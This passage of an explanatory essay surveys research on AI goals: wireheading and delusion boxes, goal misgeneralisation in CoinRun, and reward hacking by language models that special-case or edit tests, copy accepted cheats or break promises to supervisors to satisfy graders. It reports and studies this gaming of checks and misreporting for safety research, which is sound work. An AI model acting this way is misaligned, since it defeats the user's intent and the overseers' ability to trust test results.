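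Their goal-seeking agent has a fixed goal. The utility of reaching it starts at 1 and halves with every step the agent takes. But the agent judges success only by its observations. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal, while three false observations from the box would look like success. The box is then worth using if the chance that it exists is greater than 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 per cent. In one respect this agent ends up worse off than the first, because it has to replace its observations and can then no longer see the world. The first agent still can, because it only has to falsify its reward.

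Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau consider, only one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, since it learns little from observations that it has written itself. (They present these results as informal arguments and not as theorems.)

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent can avoid deluding itself if it infers what the world is like and then judges that world instead of its observations. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges it by what he believes, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them. He can still watch a film, because he knows that it is make-believe.

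For the robot, the value of a situation would be

u = P(fire is lit) × 1 + P(fire is out) × 0

where the probabilities come from its world model. If the robot is in another room and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the fire is burning, u is 0.9. If it considers rewiring the sensor, its model predicts a high reading and a dead fire, and u is 0.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples but doesn't prove that it works in general. The designer must specify the valued object before the agent has learned its model, and the specification may match nothing in the model, or presumably the wrong thing. The model must also be accurate. On a web page about the proposal, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

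*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that self-delusion can satisfy some objectives, so an agent that judges states may still delude itself. A robot whose goal is to see a fire has no reason to prefer a real one to a recording. Whether a represented end prevents tampering therefore depends on what that end is.

### Satisfying a goal image with a picture

A robot whose goal is a photograph of a cup on a shelf is vulnerable in the same way. It plans by comparing the image it predicts its camera will show with the photograph. If someone tapes a copy of the photograph over the lens, the two images match and the robot has nothing left to do. A more capable robot could hold the photograph up to its own camera, if its world model predicted what the camera would then show.

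Everitt and colleagues describe a simple example. Their agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, which stay there when it moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

A learned encoder could help by comparing what the images show instead of their pixels, but only if it distinguishes a cup from a picture of a cup. Planning also makes an encoder's mistakes more serious. Suppose that one useless action in a thousand produces an image that the encoder treats as a perfect match. A robot that tried one random action would rarely encounter this mistake, but a planner that compares 800 random actions has a 55 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. The planner will then choose the useless action over any that nearly succeeds.

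Everitt and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for rewards based on an agent's beliefs. An agent might represent 90 per cent confidence that the fire is lit as (0.9, 0.1) and, after more training, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the first number would then reward the agent for letting the fire go out. An agent could also exploit such a function by seeking beliefs that the function decodes incorrectly.

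A picture could also fool a person into believing that the cup was on the shelf. But someone who wanted the cup there wouldn't normally tape a picture over their own eyes, because they could foresee that the cup would still be in the sink. A machine could make the same choice if it predicted where the cup would be separately from what the image would show. The planners that compare encoded images don't have to make these predictions separately.

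### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent that never tampers with its reward can also learn to pursue the wrong thing, even when the reward is correct. The best-known demonstrations are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

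Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different objective. Unlike in the chess example, the reward for the coin was exactly what the designers wanted. But during training, an agent that ran to the right got just as much reward as one that aimed for the coin.

Researchers produced similar results in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

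In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

These experiments are weaker evidence about what the agents represent. Langosco and colleagues' definition depends on whether an agent's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than the output of an arbitrary policy. An observer can judge that without finding any goal inside the agent. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated value had learned to favour a location. So the network doesn't seem to have had a single mistaken end guiding everything it did.

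More varied training helps a great deal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without reward information there, also pursued the coin.

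*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst shortfall from the best possible return. It also checks that agents fail because they pursue the wrong goal and not because they lack skill. In a task with keys and chests, for example, the agent can reach at most three chests in the test levels, so an agent carrying more than three keys probably values keys too much.

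Giving the agent a goal input wouldn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If the designers had supplied the word "coin" in every level, and the coin had always been at the right-hand end, the agent could have learned to treat the word as "go right".

### An instruction and a grader

Language models start with an advantage because they have already learned from text what a coin is. A user can describe an end in words, and the model can usually apply the description to a new case. But many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their answers. For code, the grader often runs tests that compare the program's output with the expected output. The model earns reward when its program passes the tests, even if the program doesn't do what the user wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such flaws in the grading.

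*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by making the instruction and the tests contradict each other. For example, the task might be to write a program that identifies prime numbers, while one test passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to prioritize the instruction over the tests and forbade them to change the tests. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a special rule for 7.

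OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in which the researchers had altered one expected value in a large software project, and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one altered value, it passed 2.9 per cent.

How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions, but only 1 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Even without the words "pass all tests", which appeared in the loosest instruction, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. On the large projects, letting the models flag a task for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent, though it helped much less with Anthropic's Claude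 Opus 4.1.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the same kind of problem to study how cheating depends on what a model learns about acceptance. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents. The instructions always forbade special rules for test cases and told agents to write "ABORT" if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then told some lone agents that a submission counts as accepted when its code passes the visible tests, and 30 out of 68 cheated. In a team that wasn't told this and had an empty record of earlier work, 4 out of 68 cheated. When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

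Vaid considers whether agents treat the record as permission to cheat or simply learn from it a method that works. The result with the single sentence supports permission, because those agents had seen no cheat to copy. So does the fall in copying from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 per cent is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Permission doesn't explain that very well, so agents probably also learned a method.

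Models also differ greatly. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So reinforcement learning with graders doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour, although Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test.

### Failing at an end, or seeking acceptance?

One could interpret a model that cheats as having the user's end and failing to pursue it properly. Several findings suggest that models often fall short in this way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. They define goal-directedness as

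GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them as often as it liked with an inaccurate tool. The researchers tested separately how well it could estimate heights, and used the results to predict how tall a tower it could build if it tried its best. Suppose a random tower is 15 centimetres tall, the model is predicted to be able to build one of 17, and it actually builds one of 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

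Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Models have become better at keeping to a goal over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift from their goal in long tasks with competing objectives. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models resisted the pressure to drift, for example when they had to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund. But they often drifted if they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

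Models also represent what people want more reliably than they act on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models showed whether someone sharing a piece of work wanted recognition or an evaluation. Three of the six didn't act on this by default, and might criticise the code of someone who only wanted to show that a project was finished. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied a simpler kind of goal and found that a model's moves through a grid were broadly consistent with its rough internal map.

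The alternative is that the model has learned to aim at the grader's acceptance. Finding a representation of the user's intention inside the model isn't evidence against this. Graders usually accept what the user asked for, so a model that aimed only at acceptance would still need to understand the request.

To distinguish these interpretations, researchers have to change what a model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents claimed that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. In the other version, the preferences were the other way round. The two sides had to disagree, because a model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too. The measure of reward-seeking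 is

share of answers in a style when graders prefer it − share in that style when users prefer it

A model gets a positive result if it follows graders and a negative result if it follows users. The logic is similar to that of outcome devaluation in rats.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't complete its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents claimed that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents claimed the reverse, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

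The late version had broken its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it learned from any documents. So the difference came mainly from the model's belief that graders reward honesty, which made it much more honest even though it also believed its developers preferred a finished task.

Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. On one feature of coding style, the original model shifted towards the graders' preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

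This is the best evidence that some models seek acceptance, but it has limits. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also partly failed a check on a model that the researchers had trained to please users, because that model still leaned slightly towards graders in three of four sets of tasks.

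Both interpretations could be right about different models, or about one model in different situations. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on short problems when it had clear instructions to report a faulty test, which suggests it could recognise the conflict and respond to what the user wanted. The late version of o3 usually did what the grader would reward rather than what the user wanted.

A model that seeks acceptance may still have an end, because a favourable verdict is a future state that the model can describe, predict how to bring about, and fail to get. Before breaking its promise, one copy of the late o3 wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour. In their tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders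 in 30 to 32 per cent of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.
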